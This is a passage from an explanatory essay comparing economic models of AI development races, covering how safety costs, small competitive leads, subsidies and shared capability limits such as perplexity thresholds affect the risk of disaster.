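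Knowing rivals' abilities makes the race more dangerous here, because a team that sees a close rival knows that caution could lose it the race. If each of the five teams knew only its own ability, the risk at a cost of 10% would be about 0.5%, since only weak teams would take chances and they rarely win.

The levels in the table are not very reliable because the model assumes that skipping a tenth of the precautions brings a 10% chance of disaster, which could be far too high or too low. The model is more useful for showing that risk depends on the cost of safety compared with the leader's margin. Even a small percentage cost can be too large if that margin is narrow.

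#### A race with softer competition

Jensen and colleagues reach a more hopeful result for small safety costs. Each developer in their model buys computing and divides it between performance, p, and safety, s:

p = B·Xₚ^β
s = A·Xₛ^α·p^(−θ)

Xₚ and Xₛ are the amounts of computing spent on performance and safety, s is the odds of avoiding a disaster, and A and B measure how productive the computing is. θ is the safety tax. If it is positive, a more capable system is harder to make safe. With two developers, the chance that developer 1 wins is p₁/(p₁ + p₂).

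Suppose α and β are both 0.5 and a developer has a 90% chance of avoiding disaster, or odds of 9 to 1. If the developer doubles both kinds of computing, the outcome depends on θ.

| Safety tax θ | New odds of avoiding disaster | Chance of avoiding disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.7 to 1 | 93% |
| 1 | 9 to 1 | 90% |
| 2 | 6.4 to 1 | 86% |

Cheaper computing therefore makes a race between identical developers safer if θ is below α/β and more dangerous if θ is above it. Jensen and colleagues found this pattern by solving the model numerically for many settings, but did not prove that it holds in general.

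When the tax is low, developers in this model stay fairly safe even if they are closely matched. If every developer could cause a disaster, a subsidy does more good when it goes to the weaker one, because a developer that falls far behind starts cutting corners on safety. When the tax is high, close competition leads both to neglect safety, and it is better to subsidize the stronger one. If the tax is very high, a moderate subsidy to either can be worse than no subsidy.

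In the model, a large enough subsidy to a single developer always makes the outcome safe, because its rivals can no longer compete and it can spend freely on safety. This result assumes a fixed prize. A developer that also wanted more capable AI for its own sake might spend the money on capability instead. If only the winner can cause a disaster, subsidizing the more cautious developer, the one that thinks safety is harder, is reliably better only when its rival thinks safety is far easier.

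#### How much does a small lead win?

The two models give different results for close races where safeguards reduce performance only slightly, mainly because they differ in how much a small lead helps. If two developers are otherwise equal and one becomes 1% better, it is certain to win in the model by Armstrong and colleagues. In the model by Jensen and colleagues, its chance of winning rises from 50% to 50.25%, so a developer gains little by skipping such a safeguard.

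Today's AI market looks more like one in which a developer can fall slightly behind and still win customers. Several developers sell similar products, and OpenAI kept attracting customers after a pause. In such a market, the small losses that many lending studies found would be fairly reassuring if AI safeguards caused similarly small ones.

That could change if AI takes over much of AI research, because a small lead might then become decisive. The developers take this possibility seriously. They signed a joint letter, "Pacing the Frontier", urging governments to help build tools that could slow automated AI development, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*.

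### Limits that bind every developer

OpenAI now argues for shared rules, which in the two-firm example removed the disadvantage of bearing a cost alone. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed industry-wide limits in November 2026 (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*). A week later, Altman and Brockman backed the idea in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. Developers would have to show that their safeguards were sufficient before their models could pass each capability threshold.

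The proposed measure is *perplexity*, which reflects how well a model predicts text. It would give AI developers a number similar to the lender's approval ratio, which an outsider could check if everyone used the same unseen text. But perplexity measures capability, and a model below the limit could still be unsafe. The developer would also need to prove that its safeguards were good enough to pass the threshold, and nobody can yet measure that with a statistic.

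Publishing the scores would show rivals how close they are. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, that makes a hostile race more dangerous unless an agreement restrains the teams. Jensen and colleagues cite later work in which Emery-Xu and others found that disclosure usually reduces risk, except in highly competitive races where cutting corners almost guarantees victory.

The Information's *OpenAI's 'Pacing 2.0' Problem* casts doubt on whether all the leading developers will easily agree on how to slow down. Constantin points out that the November proposal also leaves open where to set the first limit, who would check compliance and what would happen to a developer that broke the rules.
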